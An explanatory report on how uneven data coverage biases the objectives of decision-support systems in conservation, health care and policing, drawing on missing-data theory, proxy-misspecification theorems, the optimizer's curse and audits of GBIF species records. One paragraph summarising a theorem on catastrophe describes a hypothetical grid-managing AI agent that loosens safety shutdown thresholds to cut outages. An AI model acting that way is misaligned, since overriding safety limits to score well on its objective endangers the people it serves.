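# Uneven data coverage as a cause of misspecified objectives in AI decision support

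## How decision-support systems turn records into priorities

A decision-support system is software that scores or ranks options to help people allocate limited money, land, care or staff. Conservation agencies use these systems to choose areas for protection, health services to select patients for extra help, and police forces to decide where officers should patrol. The systems range from large neural networks to a regression and a sorted list. Organizations usually build them because resources are scarce. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) notes that most of the world's conservation areas lack funding, personnel and equipment.

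All these systems work from records, and people do not record the world evenly. Volunteers log more plants near roads and towns than in remote areas, and doctors order tests for some patients and not others. In *SAGE*, a benchmark for models that map where plants grow, Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that less than 7% of the Earth's 5-kilometer grid cells contain any species record.

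Five steps lead from the world to a decision. First, something exists or happens, such as a fern growing in a gully, a heart failing, or a burglary. Second, someone may record it. Third, a model uses the records to estimate what lies beyond them. Fourth, an objective, the quantity that designers tell the system to maximize or minimize, turns those estimates into a value for each possible choice. Fifth, an optimizer makes the selection. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the option with the best value of the objective, including sorting a list and taking the top hundred names. Each step uses only what the previous step passed on, so a fern that nobody recorded is left out of the decision unless the model infers its presence.

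### Three systems

CAPTAIN is a program for spatial conservation prioritization, the use of algorithms to choose which areas to protect, given species maps, goals and costs. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, ran it on the waters around New Zealand, divided into a grid of 800 by 500 cells. People know the marine life there through occurrence records, which note that someone found a species at a certain place and time. Because these records cover so little ground, ecologists use species distribution models, which predict where a species lives from its occurrence records and from environmental data such as temperature. CAPTAIN received these predictions for 583 species. Its objective rewards choosing cells with more ecological value than the cells still available, and the habitat of highly threatened species dominates that reward. The optimizer is a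 neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, that selects 50 cells at a time up to a limit of 17,000. People then take the result into legal and political negotiations that the program does not model.

A health service may run a program of extra care, in which nurses telephone patients and arrange their appointments, with places for only a few of its patients. To choose them, it can use a model that learns to predict a recorded outcome, called a label. The service's records contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and bills, but only for illness that brought somebody to a clinic. Developers have to pick a label that these records contain, and some have picked the future cost of care. The objective is then to maximize the total predicted cost of the patients enrolled, so the optimizer ranks patients by predicted cost and selects the top few percent. A person who is ill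 but seldom sees a doctor has little in the records and therefore ranks low.

Patrol forecasting starts with a police database that records the place and time of crimes reported by residents or discovered by officers. A model uses these records to estimate how many recorded crimes each small area will have during the coming shift. The objective is the sum of the forecasts for the areas patrolled, so the optimizer assigns officers to the areas with the highest forecasts until no officers are left. Those officers discover crimes in the areas they patrol, and the model next learns from records that include those crimes. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect its later data.

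### The objective and what people want

Each of these objectives relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. Planners want species to survive, but CAPTAIN's objective counts modeled habitat. A health service wants to relieve illness, but its score adds up dollars. Objective misspecification is the difference between the objective a system optimizes and what its users want. It has many possible causes, and theorists have formal results on objectives that leave something out. This report examines one cause, uneven coverage in the records.

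Coverage is how completely the data record each place, group or kind of thing that matters to the decision. The recording rate is the share of what exists that enters the data. Suppose one valley has 100 plant species, of which botanists have recorded 80, and a second has 150, of which they have recorded 60. The recording rates are 80% and 40%, so ranking the valleys by recorded species puts the valley with fewer species first. If the rate had been 40% in both, the counts would have been 40 and 60, and the ranking would have been correct. A low recording rate doesn't distort this ranking if the rate is the same everywhere.

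In practice nobody knows the true totals, so occurrence records alone cannot show why a plant is seldom recorded. Arens and colleagues point out that the plant may be rare, or observers may prefer to record something else, as when people photograph edelweiss but ignore grass.

Routine data preparation can also carry a gap in the records into an objective. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) used a version of CAPTAIN to choose parts of South America's Atlantic Forest for restoration. They had 722,448 records of 4,948 woody plant species. Their measure of biodiversity weights each species by its risk of extinction, from 1 for a species of Least Concern to 64 for a Critically Endangered one. Protecting 30% of the individuals adds 0.0025 to the reward for a Least Concern species and 0.1587 for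 a Critically Endangered one. But they excluded 212 species that had fewer than three records, too few for a distribution model. Those species therefore have a weight of zero, lower than that of the most common tree in the forest, although some of them may well be among the rarest. The paper reports the exclusion openly, and it is hard to see what else the team could have done at that step, since two locations are very little evidence of the climate a tree needs.

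### Three kinds of missing data

Whether an analyst can repair a gap depends on how it arose. Statisticians use a scheme that Donald Rubin set out in 1976.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the values, recorded or unrecorded. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a patient's temperature that is missing because the thermometer was loosely attached. Such gaps make estimates less precise, but the recorded temperatures are still a representative sample.

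Data are called "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) imagine doctors who decide whom to weigh based on the patient's recorded family history of obesity. The average recorded weight will be too high. An analyst who has the family histories can still correct it by comparing patients with the same history, provided the doctors weighed at least some patients with a family history of obesity and some without.

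Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Jeanselme and colleagues give the example of doctors who weigh only the patients they think look overweight. An analyst cannot work out the other patients' weights from the records. The analyst also cannot rule out from the records alone that the doctors chose by appearance, so someone has to know or ask how they decided.

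Ecologists face the same three situations, and their choice of analysis helps determine which one they are in. In *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, Bowler, Boyd and colleagues (2024) use the example of roads, which attract surveyors and may also affect how many animals live nearby. If roads are the only such factor, the data are missing at random when the analysis includes road density and missing not at random when it doesn't. Bowler and colleagues conclude that a data set is biased only in relation to the question it is used to answer. They also think that wildlife data are unlikely, in most cases, to be missing completely at random, because so many of the things that attract or deter observers also affect species.

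The direction of the error also varies. Jeanselme and colleagues cite research in which sicker patients had fuller records and missing laboratory tests were associated with healthy results, so a missing test was weak evidence of good health. They also describe patients who went untested because of their insurance or distance from a hospital, and whose missing tests therefore don't indicate good health. In wildlife monitoring, Bowler and colleagues note that volunteers may abandon a site as its habitat degrades. The missing counts would then be lower than the recorded ones, so a planner who fills the gap with an average will overvalue the site.

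### Why an ordinary accuracy test misses the gap

Developers usually check a model by training it on part of the records and scoring its predictions on the rest. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. This check reveals when a model has merely memorized its training data, but it does not reveal a gap in the records, because the part used for testing has the same gap.

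Syfert, Smith and Coomes (2013), in *The Effects of Sampling Bias and Model Complexity on the Predictive Performance*, modeled the distribution of New Zealand's tree ferns with and without a correction for survey effort. They used 5,874 survey records that clustered in the wetter parts of the country. When they tested the models on a held-back quarter of the records, the correction appeared to make the model worse. They also tested the models on independent plots from a regular 8-kilometer grid across the country's forests, where botanists had noted absences as well as presences. On those plots, the correction raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.837. A developer with only the held-back quarter would have discarded the better model. Having more records did not help much either, since a corrected model built from just 86 herbarium specimens, spread more widely over the country, had an AUC of 0.851.

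*Modeling the distribution of a wide-ranging invasive species* (2019) describes the same problem in records of rabbits. A similar correction did not change the scores, but the training and test records had the same bias, so the scores could not show whether the correction had worked.

With a planning program, the problem also affects the reported benefits. In the New Zealand marine runs, the program counted 60 Critically Endangered species without protection and five or six with it. Quintero Ossa and colleagues are clear that these are simulated counts, which the program computes from its own habitat maps. If a map is wrong because nobody surveyed a reef, both the plan and its evaluation are wrong.

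In medicine and criminal justice, records often lack the outcome itself. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases that defendant, and a hospital learns whether an artery is blocked only if a doctor orders the test. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail when past decisions hide some of the outcomes in this way.

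In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, would go on to receive a stent or bypass. Among catheterized patients, the AUC was a respectable 0.740 to 0.770. But the hospital data included only 2,437 visits with catheterization, compared with 65,854 with neither that procedure nor a stress test. For the untested group, the researchers compared the models' scores with major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, and the AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, meaning that patients with higher scores tended to fare better.

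The two sets of figures concern different outcomes, which may explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it. A model trained at another hospital to detect acutely blocked arteries, which show more clearly on an ECG, reached 0.709 for the same events in the same untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to the way doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG goes for catheterization only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Let π be the share of patients with disease that does not show on an ECG. Among patients with a given ECG, let *a* be the chance of a test for those who have this hidden disease, and *b* the chance for those who do not. The odds of hidden disease are then

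- among tested patients, π/(1 − π) × *a*/*b*;
- among untested patients, π/(1 − π) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

In an invented example where π is 10%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, half of the tested patients with a normal ECG have hidden disease, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. If everyone with an abnormal ECG has the same 90% chance of a test, 10% of the tested patients in that group have hidden disease. A model trained on tested patients will therefore link a normal ECG with more hidden disease. That link is correct for tested patients, so no held-back sample of them could expose the error.

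A model's measured accuracy can be too high or too low, depending on which cases have recorded outcomes. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that caught 75% of true cases. The measured figure was 85% when easy cases were more likely to have a recorded outcome, and 63% when hard cases were. Inverse-probability weighting, which counts each record in inverse proportion to its chance of having been collected, brought the figure back to 75%. The simulation supplied those chances exactly, but a real hospital would have to estimate them.

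Uneven records do not always lead to bad models. Arens and colleagues tested models of 5,771 plant species against 53,336 vegetation plots collected separately from the training records. Their best conventional method had a slightly higher average AUC for seldom-recorded species in thinly surveyed ranges (0.866) than for often-recorded species in well-surveyed ones (0.850). This is only partly reassuring, because the benchmark excludes species found fewer than 30 times in the plots, and AUC measures how well a model ranks sites for one species, not how much weight that species should get relative to another. *Data quantity is more important than its spatial bias* (2020) reports that earlier studies of spatial bias in species models had mixed results.

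The questions are whether optimizing on uneven data systematically undervalues what people have measured poorly, and which remedies work. Answering both calls for evidence from outside the original records. The decisions themselves also need testing, because planners can still choose the right reserve using a flawed map.

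## How a gap in the data becomes a low score

A gap in the records can remove something from the objective, make it count for less, or leave a model with so few observations of it that the estimate stays near the average. Each of these can lower the score of something valuable. Thin data can also raise a score, so the direction of the error depends on how the system turns records into estimates and estimates into priorities.

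### Things missing from the objective

The restoration plan for the Atlantic Forest gave a weight of zero to 212 species with too few records. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case, in which an objective leaves out something its users value. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, such as the abundance of L species, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The state of the world s must satisfy a budget constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the budget. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives an optimizer a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.

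Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose one omitted attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, and would free some of the budget, because every attribute uses some. The optimizer could then raise the proxy by spending the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy includes, so optimization could not have settled in that state.

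Optimizing an objective that omits some of what matters may raise utility before lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, because further gains in those two require ever larger losses of diversity and well-being. If no attribute can go below zero, utility ends at 14.1, whereas equal amounts of all four would have given 20.

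For a species that a conservation plan leaves out, the floor is whatever survives without protection. That may be nothing, or it may be nearly everything if the species is a plant that does well on farmland. The theorem also assumes that each attribute uses some of the budget by itself, but species often share habitat. If an unrecorded orchid grows only beneath a well-recorded tree, leaving it out of the plan does it little harm, because abandoning the orchid would free no money. The species most at risk are those whose habitat contains little else that the plan counts.

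The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For each utility level u, consider the set of states that the budget allows, ignoring the floors, in which utility is at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or bad. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy will push utility down to any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. Compactness often results from diminishing returns, where each further unit of budget spent on the same attribute adds less utility.

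Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong as a condition for when maximizing a proxy does harm. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, neither can go below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Compactness holds here, and an optimizer that counts only happiness ends at about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if they began with three units of each, since their total falls from 6 to 4.25, but slightly better off if they began with two of each. Compactness is therefore too weak to establish that the proxy makes things worse than they were. It is also too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

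Neth suggests a more direct condition: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it has fallen to the floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. A planner can ask, as a factual question, whether a plan that gave up all the unrecorded species would be worse than no plan. Sometimes it would not be. For example, if two goods cost the same and one is always worth twice as much as the other, the whole budget should go to the better one, so an objective that omits the other gives the right answer.

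Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider updating the objective while the optimizer runs. In the worst case this does not help, because an optimizer might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of an included one. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of budget, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, small enough steps that improve the proxy also improve utility. The person can recalculate the sensitivities, issue a new proxy and continue until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. If the optimizer can also keep the omitted attributes constant, the process converges on the best possible state when the proxy is made up of the most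 and least sensitive attributes and updated at each step.

These results assume that utility is concave and the constraint convex, which is reasonable for many problems. The information requirement is harder to meet. As Neth points out, the person must be able to measure every attribute and how much it matters, but people use proxies because they cannot. An agency that revises its plan every five years without new surveys can adjust the weights of recorded species, but it has no basis for weighting unrecorded ones. Neth also discusses stopping when things start to get worse, which requires less knowledge, but harm to something nobody measures is easy to miss.

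### Things that count only in part

Most gaps are partial. Botanists have recorded some of a region's plants, and clinics have seen some of a group's illness. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cover attributes that the objective omits, so applying them to partly measured ones is an extension. A simple way to make it is to assume that

recorded value = true value × recording rate.

An omitted attribute then has a recording rate of zero.

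Suppose an agency divides its budget between two regions of equal worth. In each region, true value grows with the square root of spending, so returns diminish. The recording rate is 0.9 in the first region and 0.3 in the second. If *x* is the first region's share of the budget, the optimizer maximizes

0.9√*x* + 0.3√(1 − *x*).

The system shifts money until the last dollar adds the same recorded value in both regions, which happens when 0.9/√*x* = 0.3/√(1 − *x*). Then √*x* = 3√(1 − *x*), so *x* = 9(1 − *x*). The shares are proportional to the squares of the recording rates, 0.81 and 0.09, so the first region gets 90% of the money even though the same spending would be worth just as much in the second.

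The true value of this plan is √0.9 + √0.1, or 1.265. An equal split would give 2√0.5, or 1.414, so the plan loses about 11%. But in recorded value, the plan scores 0.949 and the equal split scores 0.849. An agency that evaluated its plan with the same records would report a 12% gain over the equal split.

Smaller differences in recording cause much smaller losses. If one region's rate is one and a half times the other's, the split is 69% to 31%, and the loss is 2%. If it is twice the other's, the split is 80% to 20%, and the loss is 5%. If the second region has no records at all, the first gets everything, and the loss is 29%.

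The squares come from the assumption about returns. If value grew with spending to the power of 0.8, regions with recording rates of 0.9 and 0.3 would get money in a ratio of 243 to 1. Without diminishing returns, the better-recorded region would get the whole budget, but this would lose no true value, because a dollar would do equal good in either region.

Equal spending can also be a sign of undervaluation. If the second region's true value were three times the first's, their recorded values would match, and the optimizer would split the money evenly even though the second region should receive 90%. The loss would again be about 11%.

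The nearest general theorem is in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which studies objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Recording rates of 0.9 in one region and 0.3 in another have this effect, because a unit of value in the first region counts three times as much as a unit in the second. The theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which raising any attribute would lower another. If the possible states are bounded, there is an objective of this type whose optimization brings utility down to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a utility of η or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant's purchasing system counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

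Cross and colleagues prove that bad objectives exist, but not that designers are likely to choose them. Their theorem is also somewhat reassuring about partial counting, since the optimizer always ends up on the frontier and wastes nothing. In the two-region example, every split that spends the whole budget is on the frontier, and the worst of them puts all the money in one region. Even the most uneven recording rates in that example cannot reduce the total by more than 29% from its best value.

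The harm also depends on how hard a system optimizes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI agent pursuing a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what its designers value. In a hypothetical example, an agent managing an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages, and it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that even an objective with very little information can do some good if the system optimizes it only to a limited degree.

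The catastrophe theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or at least of those outside its group, and it concerns agents with an enormous range of possible actions. A program that picks from a fixed list of land parcels can go wrong in far fewer ways, but limits can still help it. In the two-region example, a rule that no region may receive more than 70% of the budget would cut the loss from 11% to 2%, although it would cause a loss if one region really were worth much more.

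### Why the records do not reveal the recording rate

An analyst who knew the recording rates could divide the counts by them to recover the true values, but the rates can't be worked out from the counts alone. Sixty recorded plant species could be all of 60, 80% of 75, 40% of 150 or 10% of 600. If the identifications are correct, the count establishes only that the region has at least 60 species.

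If a true amount N and a recording rate r fit the count, so do *c*N and r/*c*, for any *c* that keeps the rate between 0 and 1. More data of the same kind do not help distinguish between these possibilities. If a town records an average of 30 burglaries a month, decades of monthly totals will determine that average precisely, but they will fit a true average of 30 with every burglary recorded just as well as a true average of 100 with 30% recorded.

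A more elaborate model has the same problem. If roads both attract observers and drive animals away, a regression of recorded animals on road density estimates only the combined effect, which many different pairs of effects could produce. Separating the two effects requires outside information, such as an independent survey with known effort, repeat visits to the same places, or an outcome that almost everyone records, like a death.

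Planners may need only the ratio of the recording rates to correct the division of a budget, because rates of 0.6 and 0.2 would produce the same 90% to 10% split as 0.9 and 0.3. But the ratio may change, particularly if the system's own decisions affect where people look next.

### Estimates that stay near the average

Even when recording is complete, a sample may be too small to be reliable. If observers have counted birds at a marsh on only two mornings, the average of the two counts could be far from the marsh's usual number. Many statistical methods therefore use shrinkage, which moves an estimate from a small sample toward the average of all places:

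estimate = *w* × sample mean + (1 − *w*) × prior mean.

The prior mean is what the analyst would expect of a place before seeing its data. Here the weight is *w* = *n*/(*n* + 8), where *n* is the number of observations and 8 is the variance of single observations at one place divided by the variance of true values between places. The ratio would be 8 if, for example, single observations at a given place had a variance of 800 (a standard deviation of about 28) and true values had a variance of 100 between places (a standard deviation of 10).

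Suppose the prior mean is 50 and two places each have a sample mean of 80. With two observations, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 56. With fifty observations, *w* is 0.862 and the estimate is 75.9. If the agency protects places that score above 70, only the place with fifty observations qualifies. On a scale that ends at 100, no place with two observations could qualify, because even two observations of 100 would give an estimate of only 60.

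An analyst usually has good reason to do this. If the prior is right, places whose two observations average 80 have true values that average 56, and most of the excess was luck. *Rate Smoothing*, a textbook chapter on mapping risks, describes such methods as accepting some bias in return for greater precision, by "borrowing strength" from other locations. Many machine-learning models do something similar without an explicit prior. Their developers penalize large departures from a simple pattern, and a few records seldom outweigh the penalty.

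The estimate for an outstanding site with little data is too low on average, so an optimizer that selects only the highest scores will tend to pass it over. Shrinkage also raises low estimates. Two observations that average 20 give an estimate of 44, which makes a poor site with little data look close to ordinary. If the agency were excluding the worst sites instead of choosing the best, poorly measured sites would benefit.

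A wrong prior mean causes a further error that does not average out. Suppose the prior mean of 50 came mostly from sites near roads, and remote sites truly average 70. A remote site with two observations averaging 80 should then have an estimate of 72, but it gets 56. With fifty observations the error would be small, but remote sites are the least likely to have that many. If remote sites were truly worse than average, the same procedure would overvalue them.

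### When thin data raise a score

Without shrinkage, thin data often produce a high score instead. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen for having the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is likely to be one that chance errors pushed up.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

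The effect is large when the options are similar. If all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Differences between the options' true values reduce the expected disappointment. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54 standard errors, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler explained in a 2007 correction that a simulation error had made its figures for unequal options too low.

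Errors shared across options also reduce the disappointment, because they raise or lower all the estimates together. CAPTAIN, for example, chose among the cells of a grid with 400,000 positions. With so many options, some estimates could be much too high by chance, but neighboring cells take their values from the same species models, so their errors are probably similar.

In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that an inflated estimate does not imply a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the mistake is taking its estimate at face value. Uneven coverage makes some estimates less precise than others, which can lead to a worse choice.

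Suppose every site is truly worth 50 and the agency protects those with a raw estimate above 70. A site whose estimate has a standard error of 20 passes about 16% of the time, because a chance error of more than one standard error puts the estimate above 70. A site with a standard error of 3 would need an error of about 6.7 standard errors, which almost never happens. Among a thousand sites of each kind, the agency would protect about 159 poorly measured ones and none of the well-measured ones.

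Noise makes sites that deserve protection less likely to pass. A site with a true value of 80 almost always passes if its standard error is 3, but only 69% of the time if the standard error is 20. When few sites are good enough, more ordinary sites pass by luck than good sites fail, so noise increases the total number of poorly measured sites that pass, even though some of the best are rejected.

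Raw and shrunken estimates can therefore give opposite results from the same data. Return to the invented places whose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, now assuming normal distributions. Two observations have a standard error of 20, and 89 have a standard error of 3. With a cutoff of 70, the results are:

| Share of places | Two observations each | 89 observations each |
|---|---|---|
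| True value above 70 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Raw estimate above 70 | 19% | 2.8% |
| Shrunken estimate above 70 | 0.0004% | 1.8% |

For the same true values, poorly measured places are about seven times as likely as well-measured ones to be chosen from raw estimates, but almost certain to be passed over after shrinkage.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models evaluators who estimate candidates' quality less precisely in one group than in another. Ranking everyone by raw estimates performs worse than a rule that guarantees each group a minimum selection rate. When the evaluators select few candidates, the best procedure, which uses Bayesian estimates, selects a smaller share of the group with noisier estimates than of the other group. So a system can maximize the expected quality of its selections and still choose few people from the poorly measured group.

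Maps have the same problem. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, note that very high and very low observed rates, such as cancer rates by county, occur disproportionately in poorly sampled areas. They warn that adjusting for the noise also has drawbacks. In the table above, for example, nearly all the highest values after adjustment belong to places with plenty of data.

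Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which in simple cases means shrinking them toward a prior mean. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. Uneven coverage makes this hard to answer, because the places with enough data to supply a prior for remote sites are mostly not remote. Designers can also deliberately penalize or reward uncertainty, which lowers or raises the score of every poorly measured option.

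Under-recording can also raise a conservation score, because species with few records look rare and many planners give rare species more weight. Suppose that a site earns 1/R points for each species recorded there, where R is the number of sites with a record of that species. A frog lives at 40 sites, but people have recorded it at only 10. Each of the 40 sites should earn 0.025 points for the frog. Instead, the 10 sites with records earn 0.1 points each and the other 30 earn nothing. The frog is worth one point in total either way, but under-recording has moved points from the sites where nobody has recorded it to the sites where somebody has.

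Weights based on extinction risk can have a similar effect if assessors judge the risk from the same sparse records. If assessors wrongly classified a common tree as Critically Endangered, its weight in the Atlantic Forest plan would be 64 instead of 1.

The table lists the effect of each condition on places, people or species with poor coverage, other things being equal.

| Condition | Effect on what people have measured poorly |
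|---|---|
| The objective omits it, and it competes with recorded things for resources | Undervalued |
| The objective omits it, but protecting recorded things protects it too | Little practical effect |
| Scores use counts, and its recording rate is lower than elsewhere | Undervalued |
| Scores use counts, and the recording rate is the same everywhere | No effect on the ranking or the division of the budget |
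| Few observations, shrunken estimates, only the top few selected | Undervalued: selected too rarely |
| Few observations, shrunken estimates, only the bottom few excluded | Overvalued: excluded too rarely |
| Few observations, raw estimates, only the top few selected | Overvalued as a group, though some of the best miss out |
| Shrinkage toward an average that is too low for it | Undervalued |
| Shrinkage toward an average that is too high for it | Overvalued |
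| Analysts fill gaps with the average, and the missing cases are worse than average | Overvalued |
| Species earn more weight when they have fewer records | Overvalued at sites with a record of the species, undervalued at its other sites |

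## Measuring what has and has not been surveyed

An analyst has to measure coverage to find out which of these conditions applies. Species data are useful for learning how to do this because most of the records are public and ecologists have audited them many times. An audit compares what people found with how much effort they put into looking, and the effort is much harder to establish.

### The Global Biodiversity Information Facility

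The largest public source is the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a government-funded international network that gathers occurrence records from museums, herbaria, monitoring programs and volunteers and makes them free to use. GBIF (2018) reported passing one billion records on July 4, 2018. It held about 3.56 billion by November 2025, according to *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset* (El-Gabbas, 2026). *Toward better conservation* (Dasgupta, Blankespoor and Wheeler, 2026) puts its recent growth at about 1.3 million records a day.

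Hughes, Demirel and colleagues analyzed the July 2025 holdings of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) in *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*. They found that 48% of all records came from eBird, a website where birdwatchers log their sightings. Some governments keep their surveys in national databases that GBIF does not receive. An area with no records in GBIF may therefore be well surveyed, and an analyst should ask local agencies before concluding that it is not.

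### Which species people record

*Taxonomic bias in biodiversity data and societal preferences* (Troudet, Grandcolas and colleagues, 2017) examined 626 million GBIF records from 24 classes of organisms, such as birds, insects and mammals. Birds made up about 1% of the species in GBIF's catalog but 53% of its records. The median bird species had 371 records, and the median insect or arachnid species had three. If each class had received records in proportion to its known species, insects would have had over 200 million more and birds over 200 million fewer. The same classes were already over- and under-recorded in the 1950s.

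Troudet and colleagues then compared two possible causes. They measured public interest by the number of web pages about a species, and research by the number of scientific publications. In most classes, records rose with public interest but showed no significant relationship with research. This is good evidence that researchers' priorities do not explain the imbalance, but weaker evidence that public interest causes it, because a well-recorded species may also acquire more web pages, some of them built from databases like GBIF.

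Birds' share has grown since, to 64% of all GBIF records in July 2025, according to Hughes and colleagues. El-Gabbas finds a share of 77% in a narrower set of 2.84 billion cleaned records, which covers nine major groups from 1980 on. That set averages about 4,300 records a year for each bird species and 17 for each insect species. People made 152 million records of perching birds, the order that includes sparrows and crows, in 2024 alone, compared with 221 million records of all insects since 1980.

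Coverage also varies among insects. Rahimi and Jung (2025), in *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data*, found 96.7% of the world's known butterfly species in GBIF, but only 45.4% of bees and 42.9% of hoverflies. These percentages are rough. The study used only sightings reported by people, so a bee recorded in GBIF only from museum specimens counted as missing. It also kept one record per location for each insect family, regardless of species, which may have removed some species altogether. Counting distinct scientific names could instead raise the percentages, since a species with two names may count twice. The gap between butterflies and bees is probably too wide for these choices to explain, but 45.4% is not the share of bee species with usable data, because a single sighting was enough for a species to count as present.

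### Where people record them

At a resolution of 1 kilometer, 95% of the records in El-Gabbas's data set come from 0.93% of the world's land, and 95% of the land has no records. Coverage is improving. Hughes and colleagues divided the world into 5-kilometer cells and found that cells with at least one GBIF record covered 12% of the land in 2015 and 25% in 2025. With the oceans included, the figure rose from 6% to 15.5%, so the estimate of less than 7% that Arens and colleagues cite is out of date. But 28% of the cells with data have only one record, and about half have five or fewer.

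Several causes overlap:

- **Income.** Between 2015 and 2025, coverage rose from 44% to 95% of Japan and from 26% to almost all of South Korea, partly because national institutes digitized their collections. Libya was still below 5%, and so was Greenland, which is rich but mostly ice. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that searching for species and reporting them takes spare money, as well as people living nearby to do it.
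- **Roads.** Hughes and colleagues found that sampling was heavier close to major roads across all groups of species. In many regions it was also heavier where people had altered the land more.
- **Borders.** On El-Gabbas's coarser maps, national borders are visible in the density of records. Few species stop at a border, so most of that contrast must come from how countries survey and share data.
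- **Conflict.** El-Gabbas finds many of the unsampled areas in politically unstable regions, and Herrera‐Lopera, Solé and Cultid‐Medina (2025), in *Mapping the Missing*, name insecurity as one reason why ecologists have few long-term study sites in much of the tropics. Neither study separates the effect of conflict from those of poverty and remoteness.

Colonial history also affects coverage, because collectors sent specimens to Europe and North America, where much of the expertise and many of the collections remain. Research spending explains only part of the pattern. Herrera‐Lopera and colleagues note that Central and South America have many amphibian records despite low spending, perhaps because they have so many amphibians to record.

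### Mapping effort and findings separately

An audit begins by defining the group of species, the period and the size of the map cells, all of which should match the decision. Cell size alone can change the result substantially. In El-Gabbas's data, 95% of land is unsampled with 1-kilometer cells, but only 60% with 20-kilometer cells. A planner choosing among small land parcels would learn little from the 20-kilometer figure.

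The analyst then makes two maps for the group, one of effort and one of species found. Effort would ideally be measured in hours of searching, but GBIF records seldom include that. Analysts instead count records of similar species, because somebody who collects one kind of beetle usually collects others. If a cell has 400 beetle records but none of a particular species, that is some evidence that the species is absent there. A cell with no beetle records provides no evidence either way, even if many birdwatchers have visited.

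Comparing the map of records with the map of species shows where a species count is likely to be misleading. Many records and few species may mean that a site is naturally poor in species, or that it is popular and visitors keep recording the same ones. Where records are also few, the count is weak evidence of how many species live there. Cells drawn by latitude and longitude shrink toward the poles, with about half their equatorial area at 60 degrees north, so densities need to be calculated per square kilometer.

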